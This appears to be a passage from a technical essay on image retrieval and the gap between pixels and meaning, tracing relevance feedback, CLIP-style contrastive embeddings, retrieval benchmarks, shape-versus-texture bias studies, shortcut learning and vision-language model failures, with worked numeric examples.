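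For example, a collection might have only two possible targets, a dusk scene and a bowl of fruit, which start out equally likely. The screen shows a bluish sunset and an orange. The sunset is at distance 1 from the dusk scene and 2 from the bowl, the orange is at distance 2 from the dusk scene and 1 from the bowl, and σ is 1. If the user chooses the sunset, the probability that the dusk scene is the target rises from 50% to 73%. A second choice with the same distances raises it to 88%, and a third to 95%, because the program combines the evidence from all the choices. The program could also pick the next pictures to make the user's choice as informative as possible, which often meant not showing its current best guesses.

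PicHunter's designers gave people a target picture from a collection of 45 Corel CDs and counted how many screens they went through before finding it. This test avoids the argument about themes, because only one picture is correct and the user knows which. However, it covers only searches for one known picture, which are the least affected by differences in interpretation. PicHunter also compared pictures by both colour and hidden keywords, chosen from a list of 138. Because people had already supplied some of the meaning through the keywords, a fast search using both would not show that feedback can make up for weak colour features.

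Worring and colleagues tested feedback on the more practical task of labelling a film's shots with the names of the people in them. Their program suggested shots that were likely to need the same label as the last one, and the user confirmed or rejected them. In a test with a simulated user, this took less work than labelling everything by hand or correcting the output of an automatic system. Much of the useful information was not visual, since the suggestions relied on the film's script and the likelihood that a character would soon reappear, as well as on how the shots looked.

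### Does meaning arise in the exchange?

Simone Santini, Amarnath Gupta and Ramesh Jain, who co-wrote the 2000 review, drew a stronger conclusion from the need for feedback. They argued that a picture's meaning emerges while a person is using the system, so even a very good program couldn't extract it from the picture and store it. Smeulders and colleagues describe how this worked in a system called El Niño. It displayed similar pictures close together, and a user who disagreed with the arrangement could move them. The system then looked for a new similarity measure that fitted the distances the user had set, with a penalty for straying too far from the original measure. Without the penalty, a few moves could distort the measure for every other picture in the collection.

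The best argument for this view is that a single example is too ambiguous, as with the different searches for a chair. A group of examples rules out some interpretations, and the user's reactions to the results rule out more. The view also explains why a fixed set of correct answers fits real searches so badly.

The claim that meaning comes only from the exchange between user and system is less convincing when applied to all pictures. Smeulders and colleagues themselves say that when an image has an obvious interpretation, the ideal system should use it. A photograph of a traffic light, for example, shows a traffic light before anyone starts a search. People who disagree about whether a photograph suits an article about loneliness will normally agree that it shows a man on a bench, and the claim does not easily explain that agreement. A more modest claim seems right, that many descriptions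 of a picture are stable and the exchange determines which of them matter in a given search.

Feedback supplies information from outside the image, so it directly addresses the context part of the gap, but the system can use that information only through its features. If a sunset and an orange have the same values on every feature, the distance between them is zero whatever the weights. If a user marks a chandelier, a desk lamp and a paper lantern as relevant, a person would understand the request. However, none of the system's measures is stable across the three, so it has nothing useful to give more weight to. New weights also cannot help with requests that depend on an object's significance, which no visual feature records.

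Feedback also takes effort. Smeulders and colleagues describe one system that let users rate each result on a five-level scale, which provided more information but made searching harder. The reweighting method above doesn't work with a single relevant picture, because the variance of one value is zero and the weight would be infinite. A user must therefore find several good results before the system can help, and somebody searching for lamps with colour histograms may not find any.

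### What people start from

People can tell a sunset from an orange at once, although they too start with only the light falling on the retina. The pixels must therefore contain enough information to work out what an image shows, so it may seem odd to blame the failures above on a gap between pixels and meaning.

This objection is correct about the features. Anyone shown only the three rows of numbers in the sunset table would make the same mistake as the program, though they would not make it if shown the photographs. The pixels contained the difference between the sun and a piece of fruit, but the program lost it by reducing each picture to a count of its colours.

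Another of Pavlidis's examples is histogram equalisation, a standard way to improve a dull photograph by spreading its brightness values more evenly. It changes the histogram a great deal but almost never changes what the picture shows. He concludes that the meaning of an image has very little to do with statistics of its pixel values. That is true of the simple statistics he was criticising, but not necessarily of everything a program could compute from the pixels.

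He also doubted that anyone could represent every kind of picture mathematically without losing information. This loss need not matter, since words lose information too. He required that only pictures with similar interpretations share a description. There are so few possible histograms that many pictures must share each one, but that doesn't mean every short description has to group unrelated pictures.

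People also have knowledge that no single picture contains. For example, someone who groups a paper lantern with a desk lamp has seen many lamps switched on. The early systems lacked such knowledge because their designers wrote the formulas by hand and most of the systems learned nothing from other pictures. Both limits came from how the systems were designed, not from images themselves.

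## Retrieval tests of learned features

Smeulders and colleagues expected learning to replace hand-written formulas. They called it "inevitable" for bringing meaning to the user, and thought it would probably succeed first on large, labelled collections from narrow domains. They also noticed that a picture's caption could partly serve as a category label. Over the next twenty years, the field moved in roughly that order, from labelled collections to captions.

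### From counted patches to embeddings

The first big improvement involved only a little learning. In 2003 Josef Sivic and Andrew Zisserman borrowed a method from text search to find an object wherever it appeared in a film. As Barz and Denzler describe it, a program finds distinctive points in a picture, such as corners, and describes the small patch around each one with a list of numbers. It then groups patches with similar numbers, and each group becomes a "visual word". The program describes a picture by counting its visual words, much as a text search engine can describe a document by counting its ordinary words.

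Rare words carry more weight. A common formula multiplies a word's share of the picture by the logarithm of the number of pictures in the collection divided by the number that contain the word. Suppose all 1,000 pictures in a collection contain patches of plain sky, but only 10 contain a certain kind of carved stone. If 3 of every 100 patches in a picture show the stone, the stone's weight is 0.03 × ln(1,000/10), or about 0.14. The sky's weight is zero however much of the picture it fills, because ln(1,000/1,000) is 0.

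Two photographs of the same cathedral show much of the same carved stone even if the light and viewpoint differ somewhat. Patch counts ignore where the patches are, so many systems then checked whether the matching patches had the same arrangement in both pictures. This worked well for finding a particular building but did little for finding lamps, because different lamps have few patches in common.

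The next improvement came from networks trained to sort photographs into classes. The last step of such a network has a list of weights for each class. The network multiplies these weights by the numbers in the layer before, adds up the products and picks the class with the highest total. If one class is "lamp", a chandelier and a desk lamp must both get a high total from the same weights, so training pushes the earlier layers to give them similar numbers wherever those weights are large. Removing the last step leaves an embedding that puts lamps near each other even if they share no colour or outline. In 2014 two research groups showed that such embeddings, taken from a network trained on ImageNet, worked surprisingly well for search with almost no extra engineering.

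The best patch-based methods could still compete with them at finding particular buildings until researchers began to train networks for retrieval itself. One popular method uses three pictures at a time: two of the same landmark and one of a different landmark. The penalty is max(0, d₁ − d₂ + m), where d₁ is the distance between the two matching pictures, d₂ is the distance from the first of these to the picture of the different landmark, and m is a margin. If m is 0.2, distances of d₁ = 0.6 and d₂ = 0.7 still give a penalty of 0.1, so training continues to pull the matching pictures together and push the other one away.

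### Finding buildings and finding lakes

Barz and Denzler tested whether this progress carried over to searches by meaning. They ran several of the best-known methods on two tests. The first, Revisited Oxford Buildings, measures how well a method finds other pictures of the same landmark. The second used MIRFLICKR-25K, a set of 25,000 photographs labelled with any of 25 concepts, such as "lake", "sunset" and "portrait". To avoid ambiguity, they used only the 3,054 photographs with a single label as queries, and counted a result as correct if it had that label too.

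Instance retrieval improved steadily from one method to the next, while semantic retrieval got slightly worse. Barz and Denzler argue that researchers had tuned the features to fine visual detail, and that a search for lakes needs different features. The penalty above can have this effect because it treats two different Gothic churches as a wrong match. It trains the network to separate them without training it to represent that both are churches.

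They concluded that the semantic gap had "rather become larger than smaller", which is a strong claim to base on a slight drop on one collection. All of the methods came from research on instance retrieval, so the test shows how retrieval by meaning changed while people trained for a different skill. It couldn't show how well features would do if trained for meaning on a large scale. The scoring rule was also crude, since a photograph labelled only "sky" would match a street scene with some sky above the roofs, which few people would want.

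Barz and Denzler blamed the imbalance mainly on the lack of an agreed test. Research on instance retrieval had surged after the Oxford photographs appeared in 2007, but semantic retrieval had no comparable test set. They wanted a benchmark with degrees of relevance, a range of criteria that included style and mood, and one version in which the system could interact with a user. Most current tests still use a fixed set of correct answers.

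### Learning from captions

Class labels are expensive to produce and cover a limited list of things. OpenAI's CLIP (2021) was the first well-known model to learn on a very large scale from captioned web pictures instead, using 400 million of them. CLIP has one network for pictures and another for text, and both produce embeddings of the same length. It is trained on batches of picture-caption pairs to match each picture to its own caption among all the captions in the batch, and each caption to its own picture.

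The score for this game is called a contrastive loss. Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Factorized MLLM Embeddings for Composed Image Retrieval*, use it for a newer kind of search and write it in a form close to this:

L = −(1/B) Σᵢ log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ]

Here B is the number of pairs in the batch and sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between picture i and caption j, so sᵢᵢ is the similarity of a true pair. The temperature τ is a small positive number, and lowering it makes small differences in similarity have a larger effect on the loss. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right caption. A second loss does the same for each caption over all the pictures, and CLIP averages the two.

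The sunset and the orange make a batch of two. These similarities are invented, and τ is 0.1.

| | "Sunset over the sea" | "An orange on dark cloth" |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the sunset | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Photograph of the orange | 0.10 | 0.25 |

For the sunset photograph, exp(0.30/0.1) is 20.1 and exp(0.20/0.1) is 7.4, so the right caption gets a probability of 20.1/27.5, or 0.73, and the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. The orange photograph's own caption gets 0.82, for a loss of 0.20. The columns are used to compare each caption with both photographs. The right photograph gets 0.88 for the sunset caption and 0.62 for the orange caption, for losses of 0.13 and 0.47. The four losses average 0.28. Training adjusts both networks to raise the similarities of the true pairs and lower the others. If the similarities became 0.35 and 0.10 in the first row and 0.05 and 0.35 in the second, the average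 loss would fall to 0.06.

If the picture network only counted colours, and the two photographs had the same counts, the model could do no better than chance, with a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. To lower the loss, the network has to extract something that separates a sun from a piece of fruit, but any feature that does so will work. If most photographs with "sunset" in the caption contain a flat horizon, detecting the horizon will lower the loss too.

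After training, the system can rank uncaptioned pictures for a query such as "a woman looking out of a window" by how similar their embeddings are to the query's. Pictures and texts tend to stay in separate regions of the embedding space, but a search needs only the order of the scores. Barz and Denzler give the example of Georg Achen's painting *The Dream Window in the Old Liselund Castle*. A web page about it would probably mention only the title and the painter, so searching the page's text for a woman at a window would miss it. A model like CLIP doesn't need that text, because it has learned from the captions of other pictures how to match the query to the image.

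This closes much of the feature part of the gap for whatever people often mention in captions, rather than for a fixed list of classes. It does less for the context part, because two people who type the same ambiguous phrase still get the same ranking.

### Searching with a phrase

The usual tests of phrase search are Flickr30k and COCO, two collections of everyday photographs, each with several captions. The main score is recall at 1, the percentage of queries for which the right item ranks first. *Whispers from the Neighbors* (2026) compares several models of similar size. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, ranked the right photograph first for 66.8% of Flickr30k captions and 46.9% of COCO captions. SigLIP, a Google model trained on billions of captioned pictures, reached 74.6% and 54.6%.

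Some of the misses are errors in the answer key. A caption such as "a man riding a wave" fits many photographs, but COCO's original key accepts only the one it was written for. Other researchers have published corrected keys that add some of the missing matches. Santini pointed out the same problem in tests with a single correct categorisation, and it makes small differences between models hard to interpret. In *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* (2026), SigLIP scores slightly higher than its successor, SigLIP 2, at five of the six sizes for which both have Flickr30k results. The best SigLIP reaches 81.0% and the best SigLIP 2 reaches 78.4%, averaged over caption-to-picture and picture-to-caption searches. That test has only 1,000 photographs, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model would work better on the web.

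### Finding one object among 100 million pictures

Correct matches are easier to define in instance retrieval. For *ILIAS*, Kordopatis-Zilos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) photographed 1,000 objects and hid the results among about 100 million Flickr pictures from a collection compiled in 2014. They chose only objects that had not appeared in public before then, so none of the 100 million could contain an unlisted match. The queries show the object against a plain background, while the pictures to find show it small, partly hidden or surrounded by clutter.

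The scores below are mean average precision on a scale of 0 to 100, counting only the first 1,000 results. For the last column, Kordopatis-Zilos and colleagues trained one extra layer on a million pictures sorted into fine-grained classes.

| Model | What it learned from | Score | Score with the extra layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 1 million labelled photographs | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| CLIP | 400 million captioned pictures | 9.4 | 15.2 |
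| DINOv2 | 142 million pictures without captions | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| SigLIP 2 | 10 billion captioned pictures | 20.8 | 31.3 |

The extra layer helps the caption-trained models most. Kordopatis-Zilos and colleagues suggest that this is because these models are not trained to optimise how pictures relate to each other. The contrastive loss supports this explanation, since it compares pictures only with captions. Models that other researchers had specialised for landmarks or products did well in their own field and badly on ILIAS, a result similar to Barz and Denzler's.

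SigLIP 2 searched almost as well with a written description of an object as with a photograph, scoring 19.8 and 20.8 respectively without the extra layer. Kordopatis-Zilos and colleagues wrote the detailed descriptions, starting from a language model's drafts. Another model, SigLIP, scored 6.1 points higher when they averaged the similarities from both kinds of query than when it used the photograph alone, so photographs and descriptions evidently fail on different objects.

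Newer models score higher. Tharwat, Kordopatis-Zilos and colleagues (2026), in *Indexing Multimodal Language Models for Large-scale Image Retrieval*, report 26.5 for DINOv3, Meta's successor to DINOv2, and 33.4 for Perception Encoder, a caption-trained model also from Meta, with the extra layer. They then passed the first 1,000 results for each query to Qwen2.5-VL, a language model from Alibaba that also accepts images. They showed it the query and one candidate at a time, and prompted it to output 1 if the same object appeared in both and 0 if not. They used the probability of a 1 as part of a new score for the candidate, which raised Perception Encoder's result to 54.4 and DINOv3's to 41.7.

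The wording of the prompt strongly affected the score. The same model, on the same pictures, scored 54.4 when prompted for "the exact same object instance" and 41.0 with a generic prompt. The more specific wording defined the kind of similarity the search required. That information belongs to the context part of the gap, and better picture embeddings could not have supplied it.

Changes in lighting still cause trouble, as they did for Swain and Ballard in 1991. Tharwat and colleagues found that Qwen performed well on small, blurred or partly hidden objects but much worse when they changed the brightness. AMES, a smaller re-ranking model trained on landmarks, was more robust to that change. It also scored higher than Qwen on a landmark test (79.5 to 68.1) but lower on ILIAS (41.9 to 54.4).

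Re-ranking can only reorder the results of the first search. In *Beyond Resolution* (2026), whose experiments use DINOv3, even a perfect reordering of the first 1,000 results would score only 50.9, because many of the correct images are not among them.

### Searching with a picture and a change

Some users already have a picture close to what they want. The person who wanted a red chair could submit a photograph of a blue one and type "the same but in red". Researchers call this composed image retrieval, and it lets people state part of their situation in the query.

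The strongest systems for this task now use embeddings from multimodal language models, which process pictures and text together as one sequence. The embedding is usually the model's internal state at the end of that sequence. The text can therefore change what the model takes from the picture, whereas CLIP embeds the picture without using the text. Moon and colleagues added eight extra units to such a model and trained them to predict visual details of the target picture before the model formed its embedding. On a cleaned version of a test called CIRR, their model ranked the right picture first for 69.0% of queries, compared with 64.6% for the same model with ordinary contrastive training. Qwen3-VL-Embedding, a general-purpose embedding model, scored 67.0% on the cleaned version and 52.0% on the original, a difference due mostly to the original's many ambiguous queries.

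Attimonelli, De Bellis and colleagues (2026), in *Do Composed Image Retrieval Benchmarks Require Multimodal Composition?*, asked how many queries need both the picture and the text. They ran eleven embedding models on four benchmarks three times: with the full query, with the text and a black square in place of the picture, and with the picture alone. They called a query a shortcut if any model found the target in its first ten results from the text or the picture alone. Shortcuts made up 83.6% of the queries on CIRR, and 74.5%, 38.7% and 32.2% on the other three benchmarks.

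They then had people check 4,741 of the remaining queries, and only 1,689 were well formed. The others usually failed because many other pictures fitted the request as well as the official answer did. On the valid CIRR queries, the best model's success rate within the first ten results fell from 70.1% to 24.1%. That drop exaggerates the models' weakness because Attimonelli and colleagues had removed every query that any of the eleven models could solve the easy way, and they warn against reading it as a loss of ability. Still, it shows that the 70.1% was weak evidence that the model could combine a picture with an instruction.

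Many of these shortcuts are sensible. One CIRR query, for example, is for three bottles of soft drink, and a person wouldn't need the reference picture for that either. But the models passed the test without using the ability it was meant to measure.

### Several embeddings for one picture

The contrastive loss assumes that each picture has its own caption and that all the others in the batch are wrong. Alomari, Asgarov and Thomas drop part of this assumption in *Lenses* (CVPR, a computer vision conference, 2026). They point out that a picture of one rotten apple among fresh ones can illustrate decaying fruit or the proverb about a bad apple spoiling the barrel. A single embedding has to blend the two meanings.

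Alomari and colleagues' model gives pictures separate embeddings for five kinds of reading: literal, figurative, abstract, emotional and background. It compares a figurative caption only with the figurative embeddings of pictures, and uses a general embedding when a picture has none of the right kind. Users can type an ordinary phrase without specifying which reading it belongs to. To train the model, the researchers used one AI model to write 732,405 captions for 105,669 pictures and another to check the captions.

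The table gives recall at 1 for finding the right picture among 5,500 from a caption.

| Kind of caption | CLIP | One embedding, trained on the new captions | Five readings, trained on the new captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 39.9% | 77.5% | 81.9% |
| Figurative | 14.6% | 55.5% | 62.7% |
| Abstract | 8.5% | 43.1% | 51.7% |
| Background | 8.7% | 45.0% | 48.7% |
| Emotional | 11.0% | 46.6% | 51.8% |

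CLIP performs far better on literal captions than on other captions. Part of this gap is unavoidable, since a caption about hope or belonging fits many pictures. Most of the improvement over CLIP comes from a stronger starting model and from training on the new captions. The separate embeddings add 3.7 to 8.5 points.

Because AI models wrote both the training and the test captions, a high score could mean that the system has learned how one AI model writes figurative captions. ArtEmis is the better test, because people wrote its descriptions of the feelings that paintings gave them. The best untrained model found the right painting first for 4.8% of these descriptions, the single-embedding version for 12.1% and the five-reading version for 13.4%. A version trained only on the literal captions did just as well, at 13.5%, and was the best of all at finding the right description for a painting.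 This weakens the idea that separate readings are what helps with human feelings.

Using several embeddings per picture lets one photograph match very different requests, which a single embedding made harder. The five readings are the same for every user, though. They would help a designer who wants a picture that suggests loneliness, but not the customer who wanted George V's coronation without any royals.

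### The reasons behind a correct result

A retrieval score depends on where the correct pictures rank in a list. ILIAS has about five correct pictures for each object, and reordering the other 100 million among themselves would not change the score. A model could therefore score well while placing a mug closer to a tractor than to a cup, as long as the correct mug came first. These tests do not measure whether a model's similarity structure resembles a person's.

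The score also does not show what the system used to find the right pictures. Müller and colleagues' search had matched the photographs of the queen by their frames and grey levels, and a learned feature could do something similar. To keep systems from matching pictures by traces of the camera, Kordopatis-Zilos and colleagues told the photographers to avoid using the same camera for an object's query and for the pictures to be found, and they used older camera models that also appear in the Flickr collection. Systems could still use cues that the test designers did not think of.

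Tharwat and colleagues tested what Qwen relied on when comparing two pictures. When they scrambled the position information for the query's patches before the language model made the comparison, the score on ILIAS fell from 54.4 to 52.6, and when they scrambled it for both pictures, the score fell to 51.6. They concluded that the model depended mainly on the appearance of the patches and very little on their arrangement, which is close to how visual words worked. A person comparing two photographs of a statue would surely rely more on the arrangement. The experiment is not conclusive, because another network had already processed each picture with its patches in the right places, and the features for each patch may have kept some of the layout.

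## Controlled experiments on the cues that models use

Somebody could have tested whether the search that returned several photographs of the queen was responding to the queen herself by putting one of the photographs in a different frame and searching again. Different results would have shown that the frame mattered. Controlled experiments on image models work the same way. Researchers change one property of a picture, keep the rest as constant as they can, and check whether the model's answer changes. Some experiments make two cues point to different answers, and others weaken a single cue and measure the drop in accuracy.

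### A cat with elephant skin

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). A CNN, or convolutional neural network, applies the same small filters across a whole picture. Geirhos and colleagues collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. The elephant texture was a patch of skin, and the bottle texture was a picture of many bottles. They combined the photographs and textures into 1,280 new pictures, including a cat with elephant skin, using a style-transfer program, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. They left 80 of these out of the analysis because the shape and the texture came from the same category.

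Ten people saw each picture for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions asked for the category they saw and told them that there was no right or wrong answer. Four networks trained on ImageNet labelled the same pictures. (The whole project had nine such experiments and 97 participants.) The score, called shape bias, is the share of decisions that follow the shape:

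shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

Here N_shape is the number of pictures the network labels by shape, and N_texture is the number it labels by texture. If a network names the shape's category for 200 of the 1,200 pictures, the texture's category for 600 and something else for 400, its shape bias is 200/800, or 25%, because the 400 other answers don't count.

"ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture" (Geirhos et al., 2019) tested people and neural networks on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The networks did so between 17.2% and 42.9% of the time, with ResNet-50 at 22.1%. They usually chose the texture, for example by labeling a cat with elephant skin as an elephant.

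One reason is that ImageNet rewards attention to small details. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that used only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, with no information about how the patches fitted together. The right class was among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. They then changed the style of every ImageNet picture to that of a randomly chosen painting, so that surface patterns no longer predicted the class. On these pictures, the patch network's top five guesses included the right class only 10.0% of the time.

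Training a ResNet-50 on the repainted pictures raised its shape bias from 22% to 81%. The architecture was the same, so the preference for texture came largely from the training pictures. The retrained network also coped better with noise, low contrast and most other distortions, but not blur, although it had not been trained on any of them. The retrained network did worse on ordinary photographs, with the right class in its top five for 82.6% of them, compared with 92.9% for the network trained on ordinary photographs. Training on both sets, followed by a final round on ordinary photographs, removed this disadvantage.

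### Preferring a cue and needing it

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that this test pushed the networks towards texture and the people towards shape. Style transfer covered the background as well as the object, so a network that adds up evidence from every part of the picture received far more evidence for the elephant than for the cat. The borrowed textures also carried colours and pieces of outline. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged unsure viewers towards shape.

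Their larger point is that a network can prefer a cue without needing it. It may follow texture when two cues disagree because the texture is more conspicuous, and still do well without texture. They therefore disturbed one cue at a time in 800 photographs. They disturbed overall shape by cutting each picture into 9 tiles and shuffling them, and local shape by doing the same with 36 tiles. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that mostly keeps edges. Twenty people and a range of networks labelled the results. The table gives accuracy on the changed pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

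| | Overall shape | Local shape | Texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Local shape was the most important cue for both people and models, but the basic ResNet-50 relied on it far more than people did. CLIP, which was trained on captioned images from the web, came closest to people on every cue.

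The paper's title claims more than these results support. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the smoothing filter left about half of the fine detail in place, so the 80% figure does not show how the network would perform without texture. Even this partial loss lowered the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by a fifth, while it barely affected people's. Shuffling tiles also creates false edges, which may confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape.

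Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found another weakness in the original pictures in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. People often can't recognise what is in them. In one, a keyboard disappears under elephant texture. When 88 people named the shapes and textures, their agreement was 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If a cue is unrecognisable, failing to name it is poor evidence of a preference for the other cue.

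The shape bias formula also doesn't reflect how often a network recognises either cue. A network that recognises the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, and so does one that recognises them in 80% and 20%. A model's score can therefore rise because it has become worse at recognising textures. Kim and colleagues made new pictures that present shape and texture separately and are easy for people to name. On these, texture accounted for 0.49 of a ResNet-50's combined score, compared with 0.77 on the old pictures. Their test uses different objects for the two cues, such as clocks for shape and strawberries for texture, so it measures how well a network recognises each cue, not which one it relies on more when both are present.

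The original 22% therefore probably makes the difference between people and networks look larger than it is. Still, the older networks depended much more than people do on small-scale detail, whether surface pattern or pieces of outline.

### Shape bias in larger models

Later models are closer to people. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) gave the original cue-conflict pictures to vision-language models from 2023 and 2024. On multiple-choice questions their shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%, while CLIP scored about 60%. Rewording the question could move one model's score between 49% and 72%. The only models they knew of that reached the human level were image generators that other researchers had adapted to classify pictures. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) also reports that generative models have a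 much stronger shape bias than standard networks, with large differences between objects.

Language seems to be part of the reason some models prefer shape to texture. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a marked shift from texture to shape when language guides the training of an image network. But models can also prefer shape without learning from language. In Kim and colleagues' test, DINOv2, which learned from pictures without captions, preferred shape at all the sizes they tried.

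Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, tested seven conflicts between cues besides the one between shape and texture. In one, a picture of an object has the name of another object written across it. They collected ten human answers for each picture and compared them with the answers of recent open models. The table shows four of the conflicts.

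| Share of answers that follow | People | Gemma-4-12B | InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object, not the word written over it | 67.5% | 93.4% | 56.7% | 88.0% |
| The coarse, blurred form, not the fine detail | 79.5% | 44.1% | 60.4% | 55.8% |
| The picture in front, not the one behind | 59.5% | 51.9% | 54.4% | 52.9% |
| The picture on the left, not the right | 51.2% | 72.2% | 47.2% | 53.3% |

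The three models differ from one another as much as they differ from people. Two of them are less likely than people to be misled by written words. People rely on coarse form much more than any of the models do. This fits the older finding about small-scale detail, although fine detail here includes sharp outlines as well as texture.

Gavrikov and colleagues then named the desired cue in the prompt. When the prompt specified the written word, the models followed it more than 98% of the time. When it specified the coarse form, Gemma-4-12B's rate rose only from 44.1% to 56.5%. Several of the cues that resisted prompting were hard to recover from the numbers that the model's vision part passes to its language part. Relevance feedback had the same limit in the 1990s, since a user's choices could help only if the system had a feature that reflected them. Training a few extra units inside the vision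 part raised the rate of following such cues to between 87% and 99%, which shows that the pictures still contained the information.

### Shortcuts

Geirhos and colleagues described texture as a possible "shortcut" for networks trained on ImageNet. In shortcut learning, a model relies on a cue that predicts the label in its training data but has little to do with what the label means. In the magazine article *AI's vision problem*, Robbins, a psychologist at the University of Richmond, gives the example of a medical system that learns to associate the source of an image with a disease.

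A hypothetical example shows how such a system could pass its tests. Hospital A treats serious cases, and 900 of its 1,000 scans show the disease. Hospital B does routine screening, and 100 of its 1,000 scans show it. A model that detects only which hospital's scanner made the image, and answers "ill" for A and "healthy" for B, is right 1,800 times out of 2,000, or 90%. Testing it on held-out scans from the same two hospitals would also give about 90%, but the rule would be useless at a third hospital. Copying hospital A's scanner marks onto healthy scans from hospital B would expose the problem, because the model would switch its answers to "ill" even though the patients were healthy.

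This shortcut fails when the scanner changes. Other cues that people don't use are more dependable because they are properties of the things in the pictures.

### Patterns that people overlook

A change too small for a person to notice can make a network label a photograph of a dog as a cat. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that such changes often alter patterns that help to tell dogs from cats. Many researchers had regarded these adversarial examples as glitches.

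"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as a function f that turns a picture x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero after an opponent makes the most damaging small change to each picture. Suppose the feature "has a cat's outline" is always +1 or −1 and matches the label 90% of the time. Its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8, and small changes don't affect it. A faint pattern matches the label 95% of the time, for a usefulness of 0.9, but an opponent can make it mismatch the label in every picture, which lowers the average to −1. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it favours the faint pattern.

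To test whether such patterns exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues started with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

1. They chose a new class for each picture, for example "cat" for a photograph of a dog.
2. They changed the picture very slightly, until an ordinary network labelled it a cat.
3. They relabelled it "cat". To a person it was still plainly a dog with the wrong label.
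4. They trained a new network on nothing but these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

The new network was right 63.3% of the time when the new classes were random, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, every dog was labeled "cat", and each of the other classes also got one fixed wrong label. A network that learned what dogs look like to people would then call ordinary dogs cats and do worse than guessing, but the new network scored 43.7%. On a simplified version of ImageNet, the scores were 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% with fixed ones.

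The new network learned to recognize cats from patterns that no person would point to, and it still worked on real cats. A model can therefore agree with people on labels even if its categories rest on quite different features.

This argument has two limits. First, some adversarial examples do not depend on useful patterns. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these cases "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one network. Second, the patterns may be less foreign to people than they seem. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people correctly guessed the label a computer would give an adversarial image at rates well above chance for most images. People may notice some of these patterns without using them to decide what a thing is.

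### Overlapping circles and extra legs

Because vision-language models can answer questions, researchers can ask them about a visual detail directly. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) tested models on plain drawings, which give them little context to guess from. In one task, the models had to say whether two large filled circles overlapped or touched. They averaged 86.70% on this question, which people find trivial, and did worse when the circles were close together. Other tasks in the set include counting where two lines cross and naming the letter inside a red circle, according to *Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration* (2026).

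In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of subjects that were very familiar to the models. They added a leg to pictures of 91 animals, a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and extra or missing elements to flags and game boards. Five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, correctly identified and counted everything in the unaltered pictures. On the altered ones, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and it was only 2.50% for mammals with five legs and 1.01% for birds with three. About three quarters of all the answers would have been right for the unaltered version.

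The kind of animal is a shortcut, since a model that recognises a chicken can answer "two" without examining its legs. The perfect score on ordinary chickens is therefore not evidence that the models counted the legs. Masking the background raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, so the background was a cue too. Longer reasoning helped up to a point, and accuracy peaked at about 40%.

These scores are for models from 2024 and the spring of 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue that such failures persist because models represent pictures and text differently. But they cite these same two studies for the circles and the legs, so the strongest models of late 2026 may have much lower error rates.

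### What a person could do in a place

People group a chandelier with a paper lantern because of what they use them for, but none of the cues in the experiments above concerns use. In *The Limits of Learning from Pictures and Text*, Rosenberg, Stadhard and colleagues (2026) tested something related to use, which psychologists call affordances, the actions that a place makes possible. They showed 40 unpublished photographs of everyday places to 18 vision-language models, the newest from 2025, and to 2,043 people. Three of the 15 tasks concerned affordances, asking what one could do in the place, how to walk through it and where to sit. The other tasks included naming the place, describing its sounds and saying how it might change in five minutes.

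Many of these questions have no single right answer, so the score measures how human an answer is:

distance = (d − L) / (U − L)

A separate language model turns each answer into an embedding, and d is the typical distance between the model's answers and people's answers. L is the distance between one person's answer and the average of the others, and U is roughly the distance between human answers about different photographs. The score is (d − L)/(U − L), so if L is 0.2, U is 0.8 and d is 0.3, the score is 0.1/0.6, or 0.17. A score of 0 means that the model's answers are as close to people's answers as those are to one another, and 1 means that they are about as far away as answers about a different photograph.

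The models came close to people on general knowledge. On affordances, their answers were about 0.18 further from people's than the average for the other four groups of tasks. Better prompts helped with feelings and sounds but not with affordances, and newer models were no better at affordances.

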